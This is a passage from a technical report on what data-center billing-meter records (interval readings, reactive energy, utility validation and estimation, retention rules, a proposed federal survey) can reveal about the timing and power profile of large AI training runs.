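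*Stability Enhancement of Centralized UPS Data Center Systems Under Weak-Grid Conditions* (2026) tested a remedy by simulating the same computing load with several fixed levels of reactive power. The system collapsed at the lower levels and remained stable at 0.25 Mvar. Reactive power differed between these cases although the computing did not, so a change in the kvarh record may mean only that an engineer changed a setting.

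The rest of the reactive power comes from ordinary electrical equipment. Transformers take reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of the current. Fixed-speed cooling motors have a worse power factor at light load because they need nearly the same magnetic field as at full load. Motors with electronic speed control largely avoid this. Long cables and the capacitors in UPS filters supply reactive power at a nearly constant rate. The next table combines these effects for an imaginary site at full load and at an idle floor of 25%. Positive numbers are reactive power taken from the grid.

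| Equipment | At 300 MW | At 75 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and UPS, set to a power factor of 1 | 0 Mvar | 0 Mvar |
| Main transformers | +30 Mvar | +2 Mvar |
| Cooling motors | +15 Mvar | +10 Mvar |
| Cables and filter capacitors | −20 Mvar | −20 Mvar |
| Total | +25 Mvar | −8 Mvar |
| Power factor | 0.997 lagging | 0.994 leading |

The power factor barely changes, but the site goes from taking reactive power to supplying it. Separate kvarh channels would show this clearly, but they would be redundant, since the energy channel already shows a drop of 225 MW. Any other load of the same size behind the same transformers and cables would also produce a similar change in reactive power.

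Capacitor banks also make reactive power readings harder to interpret, because they switch on and off in blocks to keep the voltage or power factor within limits. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (2026) notes that utilities install switched capacitors, or machines and electronic devices that do the same job, where a new data center would otherwise leave the grid short of voltage support. Equipment on the utility's side of the meter does not affect the site's kvarh readings, but a bank on the customer's side can cause a sudden step in them when it switches, even if computing has not changed.

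Reactive data could still help an analyst interpret the energy record. A failed current transformer, which can make a 300 MW load look like 200 MW, also cuts the reactive reading by a third, from 25 to about 17 Mvar in this example. If the load really had fallen to 200 MW, the power transformers would take much less reactive power and the reading would be about 6 Mvar. Reactive data might also help show whether a rise in load came from cooling on a hot afternoon or from a new computing job, because a 5 MW group of fixed-speed cooling motors with a power factor of 0.85 adds about 3 Mvar when it starts, while 5 MW of extra server load adds very little.

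In principle, reactive energy can reflect fast power swings that average out in the energy total. The transformers' reactive power depends on the square of the current, so a swinging load takes more of it than a steady load with the same average. If the imaginary site spent half of an interval at 100 MW and half at 300 MW, its transformers would average about 17 Mvar, compared with 13 Mvar at a steady 200 MW. But for swings between 180 and 220 MW, the difference is only 0.13 Mvar. A 1% rise in the grid voltage would probably hide it, because that would change the reactive power of the cables and filters by about 0.4 Mvar.

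### Measurements at data centers

No published measurement appears to link the power factor at a data center's billing meter to AI training. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) reports that direct measurements are still scarce at the points where the largest data centers connect to distribution networks.

*AI Load Dynamics* (2025) reports the closest experiment, which recorded the supply voltage and the power supply's input current on one workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The workstation trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and ran inference on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The recorded waveforms are enough to calculate power factor. But the two tasks used different models, so any difference in power factor might not be due to training. A workstation also lacks a campus's cooling plant, cables and large transformers,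 which affect the meter reading.

Some utilities may already have the data for a proper test. According to Zahedi and colleagues, Dominion requires permanent power-quality meters where large loads connect to its grid. In addition to the billing record, these meters keep timestamped logs of real power, reactive power, power factor and waveform distortion. A researcher could compare the logs with a developer's own record of when training and inference ran, preferably at times when total power was the same. Dominion's rules require at least 90 days of storage, which is about the length of one large training run, so the researcher would need to arrange the comparison before the run ended or risk losing the earliest data.

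## How interval readings are collected, corrected and kept

Suppose a training run raises a data center's load from 100 MW to 300 MW at 10:06. By midnight, the billing meter holds 96 quarter-hour readings for that day in each channel. The utility then copies the readings to its own computers, checks them and replaces any that are missing or wrong. Those replacements can shift the apparent start of the run, hide a pause or show a change in load that never happened.

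### From the meter to the bill

A meter stores readings in its own memory and overwrites the oldest when the memory is full. Under ERCOT's standards (2021), the meters that ERCOT reads itself must hold at least 45 days of interval data in each required channel, or 17,280 values for four channels of 15-minute readings. A battery must preserve the memory and keep the clock running through outages of up to 30 days.

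Shorter intervals fill a meter's memory faster. ERCOT's 5-minute requirement for new meters does not cover memory, so a meter with just enough room for 45 days of 15-minute readings would hold only 15 days of 5-minute readings.

The utility or market operator collects the readings by remote polling, in which a central computer contacts the meter and downloads its data. ERCOT typically polls its meters once a day and corrects their clocks during the same call if necessary. California's *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data* requires a check of the central computer's clock before polling begins. Otherwise, a computer with the wrong time could pass its error on to every meter it resets.

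At most Texas data centers, the utility polls the meter and sends the readings to ERCOT in whole days, from midnight to midnight. If a data center's load jumped on Tuesday, ERCOT would receive that reading on Wednesday at the earliest. This delay doesn't prevent someone from reconstructing a training run afterwards, but it means they can't use the billing record to watch a run start.

A broken communication link usually delays readings but doesn't lose them, because they stay in the meter's memory. For its own meters, ERCOT can switch to a cell phone, microwave or satellite connection, or load a file that a technician has copied from the meter. Readings are lost for good if the meter fails or overwrites them before anyone collects them. ERCOT gives utilities 12 hours from discovering a fault to repair one of its meters when there is no working backup, and five business days when there is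 one. It requires backup meters for power plants and points where power flows both ways, but a site that only consumes power may have a single meter.

The readings then enter the meter data management system, the utility's database for receiving, checking, correcting and storing interval data. The utility uses the checked readings to calculate the customer's bill and sends them to the market operator, which uses them to settle the wholesale market. ERCOT normally settles each day about 5 days later and recalculates the result after 55 and 180 days, using any corrections that have arrived. An analyst who requests data for the same day twice, a few months apart, could therefore receive different readings.

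### Checking the readings

Utilities call the process validation, editing and estimation. Validation finds suspect readings, editing corrects them and estimation fills gaps. In Texas, the utility must at least follow the procedures in *Uniform Business Practices for Unbundled Electricity Metering* (2000), a standard sponsored by the Edison Electric Institute and three other industry groups. ERCOT does not repeat the checks on data it receives from utilities.

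California developed its own rules when it opened its electricity market to competition. A group that included utilities, meter makers and state agencies approved the *Requirements for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data* (1998) by 19 votes to 1. The next table lists checks in a draft of the rules from the state's regulator, CPUC. The last column gives examples of how each error could mislead someone looking for a training run.

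| Check | What the utility looks for | Possible effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Meter identity | A wrong meter number or an unreported replacement | Another customer's load appears under this site's name |
| Energy against reactive energy | Swapped channels or a faulty meter | A 300 MW load with 25 Mvar of reactive power reads 25 MW |
| Test mode | Readings from a technician's test | A test load replaces the site's real load |
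| Pulse input | Erratic pulses reaching a separate recorder | False spikes and dips |

Many utilities also run a sum check, which compares the interval readings with the meter's running total, or register. On the Tuesday of the example, the site uses 100 MW for 10.1 hours and 300 MW for 13.9 hours, so the register should advance by 5,180 MWh. If one of the 300 MW intervals is missing, the readings add up to only 5,105 MWh, and the check shows that 75 MWh is missing from the day. If the recorder has stored a false zero instead of leaving a gap, the check does not show which interval is wrong.

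A spike check flags isolated high readings. One common version fails a day if its highest interval reading is more than 180% above its third highest. If the load is otherwise 100 MW, a single false reading of 300 MW would be 200% above the third highest, and the day would fail. The start of a training run that held the load at 300 MW would pass, because the third-highest reading would also be 300 MW.

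ERCOT exempts interval data from both the spike check and the comparison with reactive energy. The spike exemption makes little difference to finding a training run, but without the comparison, swapped channels could go unnoticed for longer. An analyst who has both channels can do the comparison themselves.

Other checks compare a customer's energy use with its history. A site that triples its load would stand out, and the utility might call the customer or inspect the meter. If the meter is working, the utility should leave the readings unchanged, because an unusual load isn't evidence of an error.

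### Replacing bad readings

ERCOT (2017) permits estimates for the meters it polls, provided they are based on the best available data and sound engineering practice. In one of its examples, ERCOT multiplies the readings taken after a current transformer fails by 1.5, which corrects a false reading of 200 MW to 300 MW.

That correction depends on knowing when the transformer failed. Starting the multiplication a day too early turns a day of correct 300 MW readings into 450 MW, while starting a day too late leaves a day of false 200 MW readings in the record. Either error creates a sharp step in the recorded load, and the second could be mistaken for a partial shutdown of the run.

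In another example, lightning has destroyed both meters at a site with three generators, but readings are still available from SCADA, the control system through which grid operators monitor equipment in real time. In an earlier period when both sources were working, SCADA recorded 30 MWh and the meters recorded 26 MWh. ERCOT therefore multiplies later SCADA readings by 26/30, so 35 MWh becomes about 30.3 MWh.

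At a data center with a similar backup measurement, this method would preserve the timing of load changes, because the SCADA signal would still rise when the load rose even if the scaling factor were slightly wrong. A grid operator's SCADA data may therefore be more useful than a more elaborate estimate based on past consumption.

When no other measurement exists, utilities commonly fill a gap of up to two hours with a straight line between the readings on either side. Suppose the meter loses its interval readings from 09:30 to 11:30 on the Tuesday when the run starts, but its register keeps counting. The table shows the values in MW that the utility might put in their place.

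| Interval ending | Actual demand | Straight line | Straight line scaled to the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:45 | 100 | 122 | 147 |
| 10:00 | 100 | 144 | 173 |
| 10:15 | 220 | 167 | 200 |
| 10:30 | 300 | 189 | 227 |
| 10:45 | 300 | 211 | 253 |
| 11:00 | 300 | 233 | 280 |
| 11:15 | 300 | 256 | 307 |
| 11:30 | 300 | 278 | 333 |

The straight line replaces a sudden jump with a gradual climb and puts the middle of the rise at 10:30, 24 minutes late. It also gives a total of 400 MWh, when the site used 480 MWh. The utility can correct the total, and therefore the energy charge, by multiplying every estimate by 1.2, but this makes the estimates less accurate for peak power because the final reading becomes 333 MW, higher than the site's load ever was.

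The register total can be more useful than either set of estimates. If the load jumped once from 100 to 300 MW during the gap and the total was 480 MWh, the load spent 36 minutes at the lower level and 84 at the higher one, so the jump occurred at 10:06. An analyst can make this calculation only if the record identifies the eight readings as estimates and includes the register total.

For longer gaps, utilities often fill in the average of the same hours on similar recent days. This works well for an office building that follows a weekly routine, but a data center's load can change overnight and stay at the new level. If a data center drawing about 100 MW starts a training run on the first day of a three-day meter failure, the estimates will stay near 100 MW until real readings resume, and the run will appear to start up to three days late.

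The same method can hide an interruption. Suppose the run has been drawing 300 MW for more than a month, then stops for 12 hours while engineers repair the network. If the meter readings for those hours are missing, the method replaces them with the average of the previous four weeks, which is 300 MW.

Filling gaps with estimates based on the same weekday in earlier weeks can also make a finished run appear to restart. Suppose the run ends on a Friday, the load falls to 75 MW, and the meter loses all of the following Tuesday's readings. The previous four Tuesdays were all at 300 MW, so the record shows the site returning to full power for one day. Scaling the estimate to match a surviving register total would bring it back to 75 MW, so the worst errors should occur when the register total is lost too.

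Missing readings are probably more common around interruptions to a run, because an electrical fault can stop both the computers and the meter. ERCOT recommends a highly reliable auxiliary power source for its meters to limit such losses. An analyst should be especially careful with a smooth stretch of estimated readings next to an outage.

### Status flags and raw readings

A status flag is a code that describes how the utility obtained an interval's reading or what happened to the meter during that interval. Flags can mark estimates, manual edits, clock changes, tests and power failures. ERCOT has a separate provision for flagging outages. Without an outage flag, a zero could mean that the data center used no power, that the supply had failed, or that the recorder had stopped working.

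California's CPUC rules define raw data as data that has not gone through validation. Raw readings can be less accurate than corrected ones, as in the example of the failed current transformer, where the correction fixed a wrong reading. An analyst needs both versions, together with the flags, the register readings and a log of who changed what and when. Comparing the two versions would show whether a jump came from the meter or from an edit.

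A spreadsheet prepared for a customer or a market operator may omit much of this, so a verification body should request the raw readings and flags as well as the billing data. Access is also limited. For meters that utilities read in Texas, ERCOT's rules allow access only to market participants that the customer has approved. A verification body would therefore need the developer's consent or legal authority to obtain the data.

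### How long the readings last

Interval data can be stored in the meter, the utility's live database, and an archive for older records. ERCOT requires meters to have 45 days of memory, which is half the length of a 90-day training run. A meter with only that much memory might have overwritten the run's first readings by the time the run ends, so the utility's copies become essential.

In the United States, the federal rules on keeping utility records are in *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees* (Part 125 of Title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations). They apply to utilities under the jurisdiction of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Many of the terms date from the era of paper charts, and none of the relevant items mentions digital interval data.

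Utilities must keep the records in Item 31, "maximum demand, and demand meter record cards", for one year. If a utility transfers the information from a chart to another record, it can destroy the chart after six months but must keep the basic data for the full year. Item 32, "miscellaneous billing data", covers only the billing department's copies of customer contracts, which the utility may destroy at any time.

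The one-year period probably extends to digital readings. The general instructions require a utility to keep a record that replaces a listed one for as long as records used for substantially similar purposes, and interval data now establishes the customer's peak, as demand cards once did. But this is an interpretation. A utility could argue that it only has to keep the monthly maximum, in which case the rule would not clearly cover the other interval readings.

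Even on the broader reading, the rule leaves out many sites, because most Texas utilities and many city-owned utilities and cooperatives fall outside FERC's ordinary rate jurisdiction. State regulators can also require longer retention periods than the federal minimum.

California's rules for direct access, the program that lets some customers choose their electricity supplier, require the companies that manage meter data to store the latest 12 months of usage and retain the data for 36 months. In Great Britain, the Balancing and Settlement Code, the rulebook for the wholesale market, has required companies to keep settlement data online for 28 months and in an archive until 40 months after the day it covers. The British periods may change because Britain is shortening its settlement timetable as it moves all customers to half-hourly settlement.

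| Record | Minimum period | Enough for the inquiry described below? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a meter that ERCOT reads | 45 days | No |
| Dominion's power-quality meters | 90 days | No |
| US federal rule for demand-meter records | 1 year | No |
| California direct-access usage data | 36 months | Yes |
| British settlement data, online | 28 months | Yes |
| British settlement data, archived | 40 months | Yes |

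Suppose an inquiry opens one year after a 90-day run ends, and the analyst also needs readings from the 30 days before the run to identify when it started. The earliest of these readings would be 485 days old, or about 16 months. Under a one-year rule, the utility could already have deleted all the readings from the run. For a nine-month run, the earliest reading would be about 22 months old, which is still within the British and California retention periods.

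If the inquiry instead opens a year after the run *started*, a one-year rule protects nearly all of the run's readings but none from the comparison period. Each further day of delay puts another day of the run's readings at risk, starting with the earliest. The federal rules require a utility involved in litigation or government proceedings to keep all relevant records, whatever the normal period. But an inquiry into an AI developer might not involve its utility, so investigators should ask for a formal preservation order at once, before deciding which readings they need.

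Other utility records can outlast the interval data. The federal schedule requires utilities to keep substation logs, transmission-line logs and system operators' daily logs for three years. If a single line supplies a campus, those logs might show that the campus's load tripled in a particular week. They are unlikely to include every 15-minute reading, and logs for a line that serves several customers would be much harder to interpret.

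Large customers' interval data takes up so little space that utilities have little reason to delete it to save storage. One 15-minute channel produces 35,040 values in a 365-day year, and one 5-minute channel produces 105,120. At 16 bytes per value, enough for a timestamp, a reading and a flag, four 5-minute channels produce less than 7 MB a year. Ten years of readings from a gigawatt campus would fit on a cheap memory stick. Many utilities probably keep more data than the required minimum because they use it in forecasting and rate cases, but an investigator cannot count on this. An old archive may also contain the corrected readings without the raw ones.

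### The proposed federal survey

On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, published a notice proposing an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend about 8.7 hours each on the annual form.

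A planned US survey of data center electricity use defines a data center to include supporting equipment such as cooling and uninterruptible power supplies, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report. A campus-wide total could be fairly close to what the campus's billing meters record, apart from any power generated on site.

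The notice does not list the questions or state whether answering would be mandatory. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April 2026 letter that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after a series of voluntary pilots. For the first pilots, which EIA (2026) announced in March, the agency approached 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked them about energy sources, electricity use, cooling, server metrics and site characteristics.

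An annual total would not be enough to find a training run. A site that draws 100 MW all year, except for 90 days at 300 MW, uses 1,308,000 MWh, about the same as a site that draws a steady 149 MW. If the run crosses New Year, its energy use is also split between two annual reports. The 2027 survey would collect data for the previous year, so even a large increase would only become visible well after it happened.

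The survey's confidentiality rules would also prevent EIA from giving a site's answers to an investigator checking compliance with a training limit. EIA plans to publish only aggregate figures under a 2018 law that restricts the use of individual responses to statistical purposes.

FERC has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register, according to 商傳媒. An investigator with access to the register might learn which utility supplies a campus, but would still need that utility's interval data to see how much power the campus used at a particular time.

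## What averaging over minutes does to the power trace of a training run

During a training run, a data center's power changes on very different time scales. The chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second. They stop for seconds or minutes to save their work or recover from a fault, and otherwise keep the site's load near one level for weeks. A billing meter stores only a total for each interval, so its record keeps the long changes but mostly loses the short ones.

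### The iteration cycle

In synchronous training, each accelerator processes a share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before starting the next iteration. Accelerators use more power when calculating than when communicating, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls with each iteration. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reproduces a trace in which a large job on racks of Nvidia H100 chips alternates between two power levels in this way.

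Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this cycle in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study whether it could make a power grid oscillate. Each simulated iteration has a high-power phase followed by a low-power phase.

| | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low-power phase | 30% | 80% |

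The model also randomly varies the length of each cycle by about 10% and the power level of each training phase by about 5%. Ko and Zhu assume that one dominant run makes up 90% of a site's AI load and that smaller training and fine-tuning jobs make up the rest, a split they describe as an educated estimate. They could compare the results with public traces only qualitatively, because operators keep whole-facility measurements private. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told Ko and Zhu that the behavior matched their own experience.

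In this model, a training run that draws 100 MW in its high-power phases and 70 MW in its low-power phases averages about 90 MW. A fine-tuning job with the same high-power level averages about 84 MW. A billing meter would record only those averages, and the 6 MW difference could equally come from using fewer chips.

Power cycles vary widely in length. Mughees and colleagues describe communication periods of 25–50 milliseconds, which would make power swing 20 to 40 times a second. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, quotes a typical training step of about 20 seconds on roughly 100,000 GPUs. The batch size, model size and chip efficiency in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1-405B, imply steps of about six seconds in the later part of the run. A long step can contain many shorter rounds of calculation and communication, so it may produce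 several power cycles.

The power swings grow with the size of the run because the chips work in sync. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power measurements taken every 0.1 seconds during training and fine-tuning jobs at a US government laboratory. The jobs ran on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. The standard deviation of a job's power, a measure of how much it fluctuates, rose in proportion to the number of servers. If each server's power had fluctuated independently, the standard deviation would have risen only with the square root of that number.

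Much larger sites have the same problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, where a single large pre-training job can make the whole site's power swing substantially. The peaks on different GPUs are milliseconds apart, which smooths the total slightly.

### The averaging filter

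Averaging a wave over an interval makes it smaller. If the wave has a frequency of f cycles per second and the interval lasts T seconds, the average keeps this share of the wave's height:

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

Averaging leaves a constant load unchanged. It removes a regular fluctuation completely when a whole number of cycles fits into the interval, because the high and low parts cancel. Otherwise, the share of the fluctuation that remains is at most 1/(πfT), where f is its frequency and T is the length of the interval. At one cycle per second, this limit is about 0.11% over 5 minutes, 0.035% over 15 minutes and 0.018% over 30 minutes.

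A smooth 30 MW swing goes 15 MW above and below its average. At one cycle per second, it can move a 5-minute reading by at most 16 kW and a 15-minute reading by at most 5 kW.

Real cycles have sharper edges than a smooth wave, but this makes little difference. Suppose power switches abruptly between two levels 30 MW apart, spending half a second at each. Complete cycles average out, so only an incomplete cycle at the edge of the interval can affect the reading. At worst, the interval includes an extra half-second at 15 MW above average. That adds 7.5 megajoules, or about 2 kWh, which raises the average by 25 kW over 5 minutes, about 8 kW over 15 minutes, and about 4 kW over 30 minutes. In the earlier metering example, each pulse represents 80 kWh, so 5-minute readings change in steps of 0.96 MW, nearly 40 times the largest of these effects.

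Random differences between iterations affect the averages more than the cycle itself does, because they cancel less completely. For the 100 MW run, Ko and Zhu's parameters imply that these differences would give 5-minute averages a standard deviation of about 0.25 MW, 15-minute averages about 0.15 MW, and 30-minute averages about 0.1 MW. An analyst could not distinguish fluctuations this small from ordinary variation in the rest of the site's load.

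Averaging removes less of a slow power cycle than of a fast one. A 30 MW swing that repeats about every 20 seconds could change a 5-minute reading by up to 0.5 MW. But if the cycle lasted exactly 20 seconds, each interval would contain 15 full cycles and the swing would average out. Even if some effect remained, readings 5 minutes apart would not be enough to determine the cycle length, because many different lengths would produce the same pattern.

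Averaging over minutes leaves changes over hours almost intact. A swing that repeats every hour keeps 99% of its height in 5-minute averages, 90% in 15-minute averages and 64% in half-hour averages. A daily swing, such as the extra cooling load on hot afternoons, keeps more than 99.9% even in half-hour averages.

Software that smooths the cycle can change these averages. Ardestani and colleagues tested a program that runs meaningless calculations on the GPUs when training leaves them less busy. The program can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. It slowed training by less than 3% and removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw. In Ko and Zhu's model, filling every dip would raise the average of the 100 MW run from about 90 MW to 100 MW. Turning on such software partway through a run could therefore cause a lasting step up in the billing-meter readings with almost no change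 in useful computing. A battery that smoothed the same cycle would raise the average only slightly, through its losses.

### The slowest meter that can detect the cycle

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculated how fast a meter must sample to detect training from its iteration cycle. They simulated all their data-center traces. They took the training load from Ko and Zhu's model and added a slow drift in the iteration rate, because faulty or overheated machines can slow a real run for hours. They built their own model of inference and have not compared it with measured traces.

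The method splits a 5-minute trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency that stays the same or drifts slowly from one piece to the next. A training run produces such a frequency, whereas the simulated inference spreads its fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies. The next table gives the share of training traces that the method detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of the traces without a dominant training run.

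| Samples per second | Averaging time | Training traces detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 96–100%, depending on drift |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 2 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |

Following a power cycle of about one second takes at least two samples a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels a cycle of exactly one second and weakens cycles of nearly that length. Sampling once a second is also too slow to follow such cycles.

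Two samples a second were enough partly because the simulated meter had no filter to remove fast changes before sampling. Without such a filter, a cycle too fast for the sampling rate appears at a false, lower frequency, where the method can still detect it. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 samples a second. Detection fell to 45–63% when the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter removed 90–100% of the power swing near 1.0–1.2 cycles per second.

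Kimpson and colleagues needed five minutes for one observation. In that time, a meter at their minimum speed of one reading every half second would produce 600 readings, while a 5-minute billing record would contain one.

A billing meter already samples fast enough internally, but even the one-second readings that BPA collects at power plants would be too slow. The 80 kWh energy pulses in the earlier example would also be too slow, because they arrive about every 0.96 seconds at 300 MW. Pulses of 40 kWh would arrive about every 0.48 seconds, just within the limit, but no one appears to have tested the method on pulse data. A positive result would show only that the load had a training-like rhythm, which some other computing jobs share.

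### Checkpoints and other short pauses

Some training systems pause all the GPUs while they save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. Meta found that when tens of thousands of GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for communication to finish, the data center's power draw could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts.

A pause affects a reading in proportion to its depth and length:

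change in reading = drop in power × length of pause / length of interval

Suppose a checkpoint cuts a 300 MW site's power draw to its idle load of 75 MW for 30 seconds. The 225 MW drop lowers a 5-minute reading by 22.5 MW, a 15-minute reading by 7.5 MW and a half-hour reading by 3.75 MW. If the system wrote most of the checkpoint in the background and paused for only 5 seconds, the 15-minute reading would fall by 1.25 MW.

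Frequent checkpoints can cause short power dips throughout the record. The large runs that *PHOENIX* describes commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. About 15% of 5-minute readings would contain a checkpoint, compared with 45% of 15-minute readings and 90% of half-hour readings. In half-hour data, the dips would therefore look more like a slightly lower steady level, with an occasional higher reading where no checkpoint occurred.

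Pauses to test the model can be longer. Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, pausing training regularly to produce test images. On 16 servers, power varied between about 12 and 48 kW during these tests. That job took 24 minutes on average, so it could fit inside a single half-hour reading. On a much larger run, test periods lasting several minutes could leave clear dips in 5-minute data.

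### Failures and restarts

Because the chips work together, one failure can stop all of them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU training cluster over 55 days, notes that faults in a few servers can affect a whole cluster. The job then has to stop, and the faulty machine has to be replaced or excluded before the job can restart from its last checkpoint.

Meta's log for Llama 3.1-405B covers 54 days of pre-training on up to 16,384 H100s. The run had 466 interruptions in that time, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance or changes to the run, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest.

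Meta's published log does not give the length of each stop, but Meta reported that the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, which leaves less than 130 hours for everything else. Even if interruptions caused all of that lost time, each accounted for less than 17 minutes on average. Some of that time would have gone to repeating work done since the last checkpoint, probably at normal power, so the power dips were likely even shorter.

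If each interruption had cut power for 10 minutes, about 9% of 5-minute readings, 15% of 15-minute readings and 24% of half-hour readings would have included part of one. Longer intervals would make each dip shallower but spread the dips over more of the record.

Larger clusters fail more often. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training, cites reports of a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. These rates are hard to compare because the clusters differ. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91% chance that GPU faults alone will cause a breakdown within any three-hour period on a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs. *PHOENIX*, citing work on another recovery system, reports that at about 100,000 GPUs a failure occurs roughly every 18 minutes and a conventional recovery stops the entire job for about 10 minutes.

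A training run that failed and restarted often would show up as uneven power draw. Suppose a run repeatedly drew 300 MW for 18 minutes and then 75 MW for 10 minutes, for an average of about 220 MW. Depending on when the stops fell, 5-minute readings would range from 75 to 300 MW and 15-minute readings from 150 to 300 MW. Half-hour readings would stay between 210 and 225 MW, because each would include 10 to 12 minutes at 75 MW. Real failures come at irregular times, sometimes in bursts, so half-hour readings would vary more than this.

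A developer would lose more than a third of its computing time in that example, so it has a strong reason to shorten the stops. *PHOENIX* proposes replacing a failed machine without restarting the whole job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteRobust, a recovery system that detected 38,236 explicit failures over three months on 9,600 GPUs but still achieved 97% useful training time. The remaining 3% is about 65 hours, or an average of six seconds per failure, so most of those failures cannot have stopped the whole run for minutes. The number of failures is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of dips in a power record.

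Restarts can be slow because the GPUs have to set up their communication links again. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which this took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. A stop that long would lower several consecutive 5-minute readings and could fill an entire 15-minute interval. Some faults leave a job stuck without an obvious alarm. According to *Mycroft*, the GPUs may then sit idle until someone notices and restarts the job.

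Power may stay above the idle floor during a stop because other jobs continue on the same site or some GPUs remain active while they wait. A partial stop that lowers the load by 75 MW for 5 minutes reduces energy use by 6.25 MWh. If the stop lines up exactly with a 5-minute interval, that reading falls by 75 MW. A 15-minute reading that contains the whole stop falls by 25 MW, and a half-hour reading falls by 12.5 MW.

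A 225 MW drop lasting 100 seconds would cause the same 25 MW reduction. A 15-minute record shows how much energy is missing, but not how deep or long the stop was. If the stop crosses the boundary between two intervals, it lowers both readings. A 75 MW drop with two minutes in the first interval and three in the second would lower them by 10 and 15 MW.

### Starting, changing level and stopping

A job takes time to reach its normal power level. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ramp-up lasted about three minutes while the servers loaded the model and data and prepared the GPUs. It was similar on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers. A run on thousands of servers could take longer to ramp up, especially if setting up communication is slow.

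A three-minute ramp makes little difference to a 15-minute record. Suppose the load rises evenly from 100 MW at 10:06 to 300 MW at 10:09. The reading for 10:00 to 10:15 is 200 MW, the same as for an instant jump at 10:07:30. A start time estimated from the interval data would therefore fall in the middle of the ramp. If the ramp took 20 minutes instead, several 5-minute readings would show the climb, while half-hour readings might show only one intermediate value.

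A large run may also reach full size in stages. Meta describes configurations for Llama 3.1-405B with about 8,000 and 16,000 GPUs. At 10 MW per 10,000 H100s, moving from the smaller to the larger would add roughly 8 MW, and the increase would remain visible for as long as the larger configuration ran.

Operators can alter the level in other ways. At Meta's 150 MW site, Ardestani and colleagues raised the power limit of each GPU from 960 W to 1,020 W after testing the equipment. Across 83,000 GPUs, the change could add up to 5 MW, though it improved performance by only about 2–3%. On the billing meter, it would look like a small, permanent increase in workload.

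Power changes more sharply at the end of a run than at the start. Meta lists shutting down an entire training job among the events that changed its data center's power almost instantly by tens of megawatts. Power stays low until another job takes over the machines. If that happens within a few minutes, the end of the run may be no more visible in the meter data than a restart. If the machines stay idle for at least twice the metering interval, at least one reading will show the new level exactly. The next section covers methods for dating such changes.

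### A year of smaller jobs

Vercellino and colleagues used their measured jobs to simulate a data center with about 2,840 servers and 10 MW of computing equipment for a full year, in one-minute steps. Records from the Shanghai AI Lab supplied the mix and timing of jobs, and the laboratory's own records supplied seasonal patterns. The simulation left out cooling and electrical losses.

They ran it four times, with jobs occupying an average of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the servers. The results below come from the middle and top of that range.

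| | 40% occupied | 80% occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs submitted per day | 5,060 | 10,120 |
| Mean power | 3.56 MW | 5.91 MW |
| Median power | 3.27 MW | 7.00 MW |
| 90th percentile | 6.40 MW | 7.12 MW |
| Maximum | 7.34 MW | 7.32 MW |

Power never exceeded about 73% of the 10 MW rating, even when every server was busy, because the measured jobs did not keep the equipment at its rated power. A site's nameplate capacity is therefore a poor estimate of the power its meter would record during a run.

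At 80% occupancy, the site spent at least 40% of the year between 7.00 and 7.12 MW. Thousands of short, queued jobs produced this band, which is narrow enough to resemble one steady training run. Each measured job used at most 16 servers, which could account for less than 1% of the site's power, so individual starts and stops were not visible in the total. At 40% occupancy, the load covered a much wider range over the same share of the year, from 3.27 to 6.40 MW.

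The simulation shows how a busy shared site might behave, but not what happens when one job uses most of a campus for months. The power measurements came from sensors inside the CPUs and GPUs, so they omit other equipment that a billing meter would include.

### Features that survive at each interval length

The table applies these calculations to a 300 MW site. Each figure is the largest effect the event could have on one reading, assuming the rest of the load stays constant.

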